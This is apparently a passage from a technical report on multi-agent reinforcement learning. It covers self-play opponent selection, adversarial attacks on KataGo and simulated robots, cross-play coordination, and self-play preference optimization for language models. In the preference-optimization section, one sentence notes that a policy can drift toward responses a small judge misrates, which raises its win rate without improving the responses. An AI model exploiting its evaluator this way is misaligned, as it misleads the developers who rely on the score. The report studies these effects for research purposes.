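| QMIX | Shared | All observations and actions, and the state |
| HATRPO and HAPPO | Shared | Joint data, and the new policies of agents that have already updated |

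Two companies whose trading programs compete have no shared reward to factorize, and neither can make the other take turns updating. MADDPG allows conflicting rewards, but it needs every agent's observations during training, and a competitor is unlikely to reveal them. An agent could model the competitor from its public actions alone, but the model would go out of date whenever the competitor retrained. Even if both companies shared everything, their agents could still cycle as in the $xy$ game.

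When a team with a common goal lacks a simulator or a way to pool its data, Lyu and colleagues recommend decentralized critics as the default.

After deployment, the centralized critic or mixing network is no longer used, and each policy acts only on its own observations. Each policy is also fitted to the partners it trained with. If another developer's agent replaces one of those partners, the remaining agents face a different decision process, which centralized training did not prepare them for unless it included similar partners.

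## Choosing opponents in self-play

Self-play fits a policy to the opponents it meets in training, so an engineer has to choose which versions of the agent to train it against. The simplest choice is the latest copy. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent trained this way that starts with rock will learn paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each version wins every game against the one before it, so the win rate against the previous version appears to show progress throughout training. But the fourth version is identical to the first and loses every game to the second.

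### Skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, separate real progress from this kind of circling. In a symmetric zero-sum game, both players have the same options, and agent $v$'s average payoff $\phi(v,w)$ against agent $w$ is the negative of $w$'s payoff against $v$. Let an agent's rating $f(v)$ be its average payoff against the whole population, counting a game against itself as zero. Then

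$$\phi(v,w)=\big[f(v)-f(w)\big]+c(v,w).$$

The difference in ratings is the transitive part of the game, or skill. The remainder $c$ is the cyclic part. It averages to zero for every agent, so an advantage over some opponents comes with an equal disadvantage against others. The table splits the row agent's payoffs in a population of three, with the transitive part first in each sum:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
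|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.7 = −0.2 − 0.5 | 0.1 = −0.4 + 0.5 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 = −0.2 − 0.5 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 = 0.4 − 0.5 | 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |

Self-play that starts at A moves to B and then to C, and the rating rises at each step. It then falls back to A, because A narrowly beats C. If the cyclic part were 0.3 instead of 0.5, C would beat both A and B, and self-play would stop at C.

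Discarding A for its low rating would be a mistake, because the equilibrium mixture of these three agents uses A and C 7/15 of the time each and B only 1/15. Ratings also depend on which agents are in the population. Adding a second copy of scissors to a population of rock, paper and scissors raises rock's rating from 0 to ¼, although no agent's play has changed.

If a game has no cyclic part, an agent could in principle train against any fixed opponent, but once it wins nearly every game, it learns almost nothing from further wins. Self-play keeps the opponent at the agent's level, and Balduzzi and colleagues give this as the reason it suits games such as chess and Go.

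Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that the games people enjoy are most cyclic at middling skill. Few strategies lose to everything or beat almost everything, but many styles in between counter one another.

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that very long cycles exist. Suppose each player can send $n$ bits to the other through its moves while either can still win. Then $2^n$ strategies can each be given a number, and each player can send its strategy's number, read its opponent's, and win or lose according to a table. The table can contain any set of results, including a cycle through all the strategies. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 strategies, and Go allows at least 1,000 bits. Players who want to win would never use such strategies, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't establish the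 spinning-top shape. Their evidence for the shape comes from measurements of nine games.

The shape affects how many opponents an agent needs. Suppose every strategy in a higher layer of a game beats every strategy in the layers below. If a population contains a whole layer, a newcomer that beats every member must come from a higher layer. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that training with a fixed-size population converges in such games if each newcomer beats every current member and the population is at least as large as the lowest layer it occupies. On this account, agents need the most varied opponents in the middle of training.

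### Past copies and neural fictitious self-play

An agent that trains against randomly chosen past copies follows a version of fictitious play. In rock-paper-scissors, if every past copy plays rock or paper, the agent switches to scissors only once the paper players outnumber the rock players by more than two to one. If it trained against only the latest copy, it would switch after the first paper player. In two-player zero-sum games, this method converges as fictitious play does if each new policy is a best response to the mixture of all past ones. But the engineer has to keep every policy, and the agent spends more and more of its games beating weak old ones.

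Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced the stored policies with a network that imitates their average. In their method, neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), each agent has two networks:

- The best-response network uses deep Q-learning on a memory of recent games.
- The average-policy network learns to predict the agent's own past best-response actions, using a random sample from the whole of training.

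In each game, the agent follows its best-response network with probability 0.1 and its average-policy network otherwise. Opponents therefore mostly face its average policy, which changes slowly. The agent has to play some best responses because they are the only actions it records for the average-policy network to imitate.

Imitation also avoids the problem with averaging policies state by state, which cut the reward from ½ to ¼ in the earlier example with two junctions. In the recorded games, a player who turns left at the first junction always turns left at the second. A network that takes the earlier turn as input learns to repeat it and earns the full ½.

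In Leduc poker, a small six-card game, NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06. Deep Q-learning's greedy policy remained highly exploitable, and its average policy didn't approach equilibrium either. NFSP diverged when Heinrich and Silver trained the average-policy network only on recent actions. In Limit Texas Hold'em, a full-sized poker game, NFSP lost to the top three programs from a 2014 competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 thousandths for a player that always folds.

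### Policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past policy equal weight. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method that can weight them by how they perform against each other, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). It repeats these steps:

1. Play the policies in the population against each other and record their average payoffs in a matrix, the meta-game.
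2. Use a solver to give each policy a probability, for example by finding an equilibrium of the meta-game.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn with those probabilities.
4. Add the new policy to the population, along with its row and column in the matrix.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO with an equilibrium solver stops after adding two policies:

| Population | Equilibrium of the meta-game | Best response | Exploitability of the mixture |
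|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | None gains | 0 |

The solver determines the opponents. If it puts all the weight on the newest policy, the method cycles as self-play does, and equal weights give fictitious play. With an equilibrium solver and exact best responses, PSRO is the double oracle algorithm, which reaches an equilibrium in any finite two-player game. Each round either adds a missing policy or finds that neither player can gain by leaving the current mixture, and there are finitely many deterministic policies to add. Lanctot and colleagues point out that the algorithm may have to add all of them, as it does here. Exploitability can also stay at its maximum until the last addition.

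Deep reinforcement learning doesn't provide exact best responses, and it gives no bound on how far a response falls short of the best one. If each response were known to earn within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, PSRO could still stop with a guarantee that neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$. Without that bound, when a new policy fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may be an equilibrium, or training may have missed a weakness. The meta-game is also an estimate. With wins and losses worth ±1, the average over 1,000 games between evenly matched policies has a standard error of about 0.03.

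In Leduc poker, PSRO's exploitability fell faster than NFSP's at first but then levelled off, and NFSP's ended lower. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP can learn how to randomize at each decision, while PSRO picks a whole policy at the start of each game. PSRO earned more than NFSP against fixed, weaker opponents.

Another drawback of training only against the equilibrium mixture is that the new policy never sees situations that those opponents avoid. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy some minimum probability in the mixture.

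Balduzzi and colleagues changed the opponents in a different way, training each agent in the equilibrium mixture only against the members it beats or ties with. If rock instead trained to do better against paper, it would become more like scissors, and the population would lose variety. They tested this variant on Colonel Blotto, where players divide ten coins among three areas and the higher bid wins each area. The variant outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play, which did about equally well, and the final self-play agent came last. But a population of all the agents from the self-play run slightly outperformed ordinary PSRO and fictitious play, so much of self-play's disadvantage in this game came from throwing away old agents.

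### AlphaStar's league

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used a more elaborate population to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the full game of StarCraft II. All the agents started from networks that imitated human players. The league had three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** are the ones to be deployed. They play 35% of their games against current main agents and 50% against past players from the whole league. The other 15% are against past main agents they can no longer beat and past main exploiters.
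- **Main exploiters** look for weaknesses in the main agents. Once they beat all the main agents in over 70% of games, or run out of time, the league saves a copy and they start again from the imitation network.
- **League exploiters** train against past players from the whole league to find strategies that none of them can beat. After saving a copy, they restart with a probability of 25%.

When choosing among past players, a main agent weights each opponent by $(1-x)^p$, where $x$ is its probability of beating that opponent and $p$ sets how strongly it favours difficult ones. With $p=2$ and three opponents that it beats 95%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays 0.3%, 28% and 72% of these games against them, respectively. Uniform sampling would give each opponent a third of the games.

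Twelve agents trained for 44 days and saved almost 900 players. The final main agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players.

Vinyals and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified setting with one map, one match-up and no exploiters. Elo measures strength against a set of test agents, and the last column shows how badly agents forget how to beat their past versions.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions, averaged over training |
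|---|---|---|
| Latest copies | 1519 | 46% |
| Past players, uniform | 1143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by difficulty | 1273 | 70% |
| Half latest copies, half weighted past players | 1540 | 71% |

Training against the latest copies produced almost the highest Elo but the most forgetting. Training only against past players led to less forgetting but a lower Elo, and an even mixture of the two did well on both.

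Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1824. The test agents included 20 league exploiters from a full league run, which may have favoured agents trained with exploiters. Human data made a much larger difference, as agents trained without it reached only 149. The exploiters also depend on human data, since they restart from the imitation network.

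The finished league fits the claim that strong play is less cyclic. Among the players of one StarCraft race, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included an exploiter and about 200 among main agents alone. There were more exploiters than main agents, but not enough to explain the gap. If exploiters made up three quarters of the players and every group of three players were equally likely to form a cycle, the ratio would be about 63 to 1 instead of 15,000 to 1.

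Reproducing a league takes a lot of compute. *TStarBot-X* (2020) describes an attempt that used one main agent and four exploiters and generated data at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed.

### Where plain self-play has been enough

Self-play with no league or meta-game has succeeded most clearly in games without hidden information. Heinrich and Silver cite TD-Gammon, which learned to play backgammon at a world-class level this way. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch by combining self-play with tree search, and how AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

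This pattern has a theoretical explanation. In a finite two-player zero-sum game without hidden information or simultaneous moves, repeated best responses converge if each one picks the best move in every position, including positions the current opponent never reaches. The first response gets the last move right whatever the opponent does, the next gets the last two moves right, and so on back to the start. This argument fails in rock-paper-scissors because the players choose without seeing each other's move, so no choice is best whatever the opponent does. Neural networks only approximate these responses, and *Learning to Play* still describes stable self-play as difficult.

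More recent results suggest that plain self-play can also work with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with ordinary policy-gradient self-play. The reward depended only on whether the agent won or lost, and training took seven days on four graphics processors. The agent topped the public ranking in all ten weeks of a trial and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. The deployed agent used a running average of the network's weights, which consistently played better than the latest weights, so it still drew on earlier versions of itself.

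*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) reports that Ataraxos, an agent for the board game Stratego, convincingly beat the most decorated human player in the game's history. Ataraxos used far less computing power than earlier systems. But it also searches ahead during play, so its success can't be credited to self-play alone.

These results are consistent with those of Rudolph and colleagues, who found that generic policy gradient methods are competitive with other algorithms, including those based on the double oracle. Early evidence against plain self-play, such as Heinrich and Silver's poker experiment, came partly from deep Q-learning. Unlike policy gradient methods, deep Q-learning can't learn to randomize.

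Much recent work on PSRO tries to reduce the data and computation it needs. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) tries to reduce the experience needed for best responses, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the need to simulate games. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses language models to generate policies that people can read.

Wins against humans are weaker evidence than low exploitability. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues note that this didn't test whether people could exploit it in repeated play. The strongest Generals.io players had more chance to look for weaknesses, since one match lasted 256 games. But an adversary trained against a frozen copy of the agent could play millions of games.

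## How self-play-trained agents fare against new opponents and partners

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy could withstand even an adversary trained specifically to beat it. Self-play aims to produce such a policy, but a high win rate doesn't show that it has.

### What an equilibrium guarantees

Let $u(\pi_1,\pi_2)$ be the first player's average payoff in a two-player zero-sum game. A pair of policies $(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)$ is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone. The second player gains by lowering $u$, so for every policy $\pi_2$,

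$$u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2)\ge u(\pi_1^*,\pi_2^*)-\varepsilon.$$

If the game is symmetric and both players use the same policy, the right-hand side is $-\varepsilon$, because a policy's average payoff against itself is zero. The policy's average payoff against any opponent is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ below the game's value of zero. With wins worth 1, losses worth −1 and $\varepsilon=0.02$, no opponent can win more than 51% of games, even if it knows the policy in advance. In an asymmetric game the bound is $2\varepsilon$, since the pair's own payoff may be $\varepsilon$ below the value.

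In these games, the first player's policy from one exact equilibrium and the second player's policy from another also form an equilibrium.

None of this holds in a coordination game. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each earns 1 if both keep to their left or both keep to their right, and 0 otherwise. One training run may settle on left and another on right. The drivers within each run are in equilibrium and earn 1, but a driver from the first run earns 0 when paired with a driver from the second. If each run settles on left or right with equal probability, drivers average 1 with their training partners and ½ with partners from other runs.

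The guarantee also fails with three or more players, even if their rewards sum to zero, because one player's deviation may lower the agent's reward and raise a third player's.

### Measuring exploitability

In a small game, a computer can calculate a frozen policy's exploitability exactly by working backward from the last move to find the best response. At each of the opponent's decisions, the computer weights the hidden cards the policy might hold by how likely the policy was to reach that point with them, then picks the best action.

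Exploitability cannot be computed exactly in Go, which has about $10^{172}$ possible states (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). Researchers instead train an opponent against the frozen policy, as Littman did with his soccer challengers in 1994. The opponent's average score minus the value of the game is a lower bound on the policy's exploitability. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and the players alternate colours, the value of Go is zero, so an opponent that wins a share $w$ of its games proves an exploitability of at least $2w-1$. If the opponent wins no more than half its games, a better opponent might still exploit the policy.

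### Adversarial policies in simulated robotics

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to attack published agents that control simulated robots. These victims had trained in pairs, against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents, for at least 680 million time steps. The adversaries trained with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. They could observe the victims' actions but had no access to their networks.

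In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker from the original self-play run won 47% of the time. An adversarial blocker won 86% of the time against the same runner. It stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The original pair was therefore far from equilibrium, since the blocker could gain 39 percentage points by changing only its own policy.

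Gleave and colleagues tested whether the runner was reacting to the sight of the blocker by replacing the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, but it lost to the ordinary blocker 78% of the time, up from 47% when it could see. Unfamiliar behaviour alone didn't confuse the runner, as blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

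The attack's success varied with the victim. In a sumo game, where a player who falls over loses, the adversary knelt in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The attack was also much less successful against four-legged robots.

Training the runners further against the adversary cut its win rate to about 10%. But a runner that trained only against the adversary lost the ability to play against the ordinary blocker. New adversaries also beat the retrained runners at least as often as before, this time by tripping them.

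### The cyclic weakness of Go programs

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and combines a neural network with a tree search. Its strength depends partly on how many search steps, called "visits", it takes before each move.

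The adversary trained against frozen copies of KataGo, beginning with early, weak versions. It could predict KataGo's replies by querying the network but couldn't see the weights. The first attack tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, and won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A simple rule against early passing stopped this attack completely, so Wang and colleagues trained a second adversary against the patched program.

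The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched program without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. It also won 72% of 50 games against the original program at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo.

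The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo, so the results form a cycle. Czarnecki and colleagues' claim that games become less cyclic at high skill may still hold for the strategies people normally use. But their convergence theorem assumes that every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy below it, and KataGo loses to a player that amateurs beat.

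Attackers don't need access to the program they want to beat. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the adversary's game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot over 90% of the time on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

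Self-play could miss such a weakness because it corrects a mistake only when an opponent punishes it. If both copies misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, neither learns to attack them. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) consider self-play a likely cause. The main alternative, suggested by KataGo's developer, is that the program's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, judges groups by a local rule that fails on large ones. Tseng and colleagues cast doubt on this explanation by training a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, and finding the same weakness. Every program involved uses both deep learning and self-play, so the experiment can't show which of the two is responsible.

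### Defences that stop old attacks

Tseng and colleagues tested the transformer and two other defences. In one, KataGo's developer had already added positions from the cyclic attack to a small share of KataGo's self-play games. In the other, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

All three defences held up well against the original adversary, which won only 2.5% of games even against the transformer at 512 visits. Newly trained adversaries did much better:

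| Defence | New adversary's attack | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic (same adversary) | 65,536 | 27% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic (same adversary) | 4,096 | 4% |
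| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic (ninth-round adversary) | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. KataGo needs about 64 visits to be superhuman, while the transformer needs about 32,768 to reach top human level.

The defences made attacks harder. At 4,096 visits, the original adversary won 97% of games against KataGo's 2022 network, and the later adversary won 65% against the December 2023 network. More search also helped against any given adversary. But the adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round defence used less than 5% of the defender's training compute.

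The nine rounds also show why a failed attack is weak evidence of safety. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions they were meant to beat, which made those versions look robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those versions, even when they searched heavily.

Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might work as a defense, since defending against any one of them takes little compute. The main obstacle is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training against them. They also suggest trying PSRO or DeepNash's method, which might discover such attacks during training.

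*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports better results for a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. On 24 recorded games by the cyclic adversary, it reduced the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. However, both networks learned from human games rather than self-play. The test also used old attacks, against which all of the defences above did well.

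### How much the weakness matters

KataGo remains extremely strong against ordinary opponents. In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1, but only with a two-stone handicap. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that, before the deciding game began, this head start gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning it. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the handicap. International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that before the match he had called it "currently impossible" to beat AI in an even game.

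Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the cyclic weakness before their work, although professionals had used KataGo since 2019. Average strength may therefore be what matters in a training partner or an analysis tool. Average strength is much less reassuring in a trading program whose competitors profit from its mistakes, especially if they can practise on a similar program. A frozen program also keeps making the same mistake, whereas amateurs can easily learn to avoid the cyclic one. Tseng and colleagues mention that defences could keep learning during deployment, but they didn't test any that do.

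### Partners from other training runs

Agents can also overfit to their training partners without any adversary. Lanctot and colleagues measured this with joint-policy correlation. They ran the same independent learning algorithm several times and paired the first player from each run with the second player from every run. If $\bar D$ is the average reward with the original partner and $\bar O$ the average with the others, the proportional loss is

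$$\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}.$$

In a laser-tag game where each agent sees only part of a small maze, average reward fell 34%, from 30.44 to 20.03, when agents faced new opponents. Reward barely fell in games that needed little coordination. Both players in laser tag score by tagging the other, so even competing agents can come to rely on each other's habits.

In Hanabi, where players can't see their own cards, agents trained together can give hints private meanings. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of a "blue" hint that means "play your leftmost card." This works well in self-play but badly with a partner who takes the hint literally. Researchers test for such conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

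Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate the problem with a game in which two players earn a reward only if they choose the same one of ten levers. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents trained together by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but agents from separate runs match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. They would earn 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, the only one they can single out without agreeing beforehand.

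Other-play, Hu and colleagues' training method, randomly relabels interchangeable parts of the game for each agent, such as the card colours in Hanabi. Agents trained this way cannot rely on arbitrary labels, so they choose the tenth lever. The designer has to know which parts are interchangeable. Other-play improved cross-play in Hanabi, and in preliminary tests it also improved scores with human partners.

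*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares other-play with a method whose first level avoids conventions altogether. The scores are for three-player Hanabi, out of 25:

| Method | With copies of itself | With agents from other runs | With a bot that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 23.98 | 17.36 | 12.18 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.52 | 20.41 | 13.10 |

Off-belief learning scores about 3.5 points lower in self-play and 3 points higher in cross-play. But both methods score much lower with the imitation bot, so good cross-play doesn't imply good play with people. Cross-play between runs that differ only in their random seed is a fairly easy test, because the runs share the same code and settings. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how sensitive such methods are to implementation details.

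In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe but need temporary allies to make progress, so the same player can be both a partner and an opponent. In the "no-press" version, players can't exchange messages. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. Six copies of DORA did very well against a single outsider, but one DORA among six human-like players did much worse. An agent from one DORA run also couldn't compete among six copies from another, apparently because the runs had reached incompatible equilibria. The equilibrium a run reached depended on how training started, and some equilibria worked far better than others with human-like players.

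### What a self-play win rate measures

Poker and Stratego have hidden information, but their two-player versions are zero-sum, so an equilibrium policy would be safe against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm reported in 2018 that the poker program Libratus had beaten top professionals. Lanctot and colleagues note that Libratus relied heavily on regret minimization. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy from regret minimization approaches an equilibrium, so the method directly targets low exploitability. More recently, the techniques behind Ataraxos, the self-play program that beat Stratego's most decorated player, were also used to beat three multi-time world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant.

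These victories are much better evidence of strength than a self-play score, because the human players had not trained with the programs. But they don't give an upper bound on exploitability. Go is also a two-player zero-sum game, and KataGo had an excellent record against people before anyone trained an adversary to beat it.

An agent playing an exact copy of itself wins half of its decisive games at any level of skill, so only games against different opponents are informative. A win rate against a group of opponents is an average over that group, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the agent. If an agent wins all 1,000 games against randomly chosen members of a group, we can be 95% confident that it would lose fewer than 0.3% of games against that group, but the result gives no such limit for an opponent outside the group. In cooperative games, a high self-play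 score shows only that agents can work with partners who share their conventions.

Developers can test for both problems by reporting cross-play scores and training adversaries against the final policy. A failed attack may only mean that the adversary needed more training, so the adversary's win rate is most useful when reported with the compute it used and the amount of search the defender was allowed.

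## Self-play training of language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers often fine-tune these models with reinforcement learning, treating a complete response as one action. In self-play, the reward for a response also depends on what another copy of the model, or another model in training, produces. The theory that applies depends on the arrangement:

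| Arrangement | What the players do | Rewards | Closest theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference game | Both answer the same prompt, and a judge picks one response | Always add up to 1 | Zero-sum matrix games |
| Language game | They take turns in a game such as poker | Always add up to 0 | Zero-sum Markov games |
| Proposer and solver | One writes a task and the other attempts it | Sum varies | General-sum games |

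A preference game counts as zero-sum because subtracting ½ from each reward makes them cancel.

### Preferences that no score can fit

Fine-tuning from human feedback usually begins with people comparing pairs of responses. Developers then fit a reward model that gives each response $y$ a score $r(y)$. They typically use the Bradley–Terry formula, under which people prefer $y$ to $y'$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r(y')-r(y)})$. Learning to write high-scoring responses is a single-agent problem, since the scores don't depend on what any other model writes.

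*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) describes a population of three equally large groups whose combined preferences no set of scores fits. One group always prefers response A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. When A is compared with B, A gets all the votes of one group and half the votes of the other two, or two thirds in total. The table gives the share of votes for the row response.

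| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| B | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two thirds of the votes. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each winner must score 0.69 higher than the loser, so A would have to score 2.08 higher than itself, which is impossible. Scores can describe only the transitive part of a game, and this game is entirely cyclic.

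If a player always writes A, an opponent that writes C wins two thirds of the time. If the player instead picks each response with probability 1/3, every opposing response wins (1/2 + 2/3 + 1/3)/3 = 1/2 of the time. The even mixture is therefore the equilibrium.

Small changes in the population affect the two approaches very differently. Suppose the group that prefers C to A shrinks to 31.3% and the other two grow to 34.3% each. A now gets the highest score, so a model that maximizes the score always writes A, although C still beats A 65.7% of the time. The equilibrium barely moves, to 34.3% each for A and C and 31.3% for B.

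### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability $\mathcal P(y\succ y')$ that people prefer the first. They then look for an equilibrium policy, whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy. This win rate is computed from the preference model's estimates, so if they are inaccurate, people may prefer another policy's responses more than half the time.

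To keep the policy close to a reference model $\mu$, they subtract $\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\mu)$ from each player's payoff and add the same penalty for the opponent. The regularized game has exactly one equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, plays against a blend of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta_t\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta_t\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^\mu(y)\,e^{\eta_t\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t^\mu)}.$$

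Responses that beat the blend become more likely. With suitable step sizes $\eta_t$, the current policy's divergence from the regularized equilibrium after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau=0.1$, the bound falls to 0.01 after about 80,000 updates. The bound applies to the current policy, so developers don't need to store past policies, which would take considerable space with large models.

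The proof assumes exact updates to a table that holds a separate probability for every response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens. Munos and colleagues therefore used a policy-gradient version for their neural networks, for which they did not prove convergence.

Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarizing text, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version gave the reference a weight of 0.125 in the blend. It won 59% of comparisons with plain self-play and 60% with a model trained with a reward model. They caution that the second comparison is hard to interpret, because the preference model and the reward model may differ in quality.

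Their results also contain a weak cycle. The reward-trained model beat plain self-play, which beat an average of past policies, which beat the reward-trained model. Each win rate was only about 51%, so this could easily be noise.

### Self-play preference optimization

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, use multiplicative weights, with the previous version of the model as the opponent. For each prompt, the model writes several responses and a preference model compares them all. Training then tries to satisfy

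$$\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y)}{\pi_t(y)}=\eta\left(\mathcal P(y\succ\pi_t)-\tfrac12\right),$$

so a response that wins more than half its comparisons becomes more likely.

Their theorem guarantees that the average of the first $T$ policies approximates equilibrium with an error at most proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, if each round finds the exact solution to its fitting problem. The latest policy has no such guarantee. In the three-response game with $\eta=1$, exact updates that start near the even mixture circle it about once every 65 rounds and move about 35% further from it with each loop. The smaller steps used in the theorem only slow this spiral, so a developer would have to keep all $T$ models to use the guarantee.

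The method still raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark by more than 11 percentage points, to 28.5%.

The judge in that experiment had only 0.4 billion parameters. *RSPO* (2025) warns that after many rounds the policy can move far from the reference, to responses that such a judge evaluates inaccurately. Further training may then raise the win rate without improving the responses. To prevent this, the paper proposes regularizing the policy towards the reference. *S-SPPO* (2026) argues that the size of the judge's preference is uncalibrated, and adjusts it for how similar the two responses are in meaning.

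### Making the latest policy converge

Later methods try to guarantee convergence for the model that developers deploy. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) prove in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* that the current policy converges exponentially fast in the regularized game and at a polynomial rate in the original game.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) remove the regularization in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the current policy eventually converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium of the original game, provided some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The three-response game meets this condition, but would not if we added a fourth response that loses to the other three. A language model has many such losing responses available, because most strings of tokens are gibberish that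 would lose to any sensible answer.

Those guarantees don't cover policies whose probabilities all depend on the same neural network weights. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) prove that self-play policy gradient makes the current policy converge in this shared-parameter setting under several conditions. One is that the gradient can be close to zero only when the policy is close to a best response to itself. This condition holds for tabular policies with suitable safeguards and for some other parameterizations, but it may not hold for a large language model.

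The proof also requires a strong enough pull towards the reference. Its target is a best response to the current policy, so noise in the gradient moves the target as well as the policy. Larger and larger batches of comparisons control this noise. When the policy depends on a prompt, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many.

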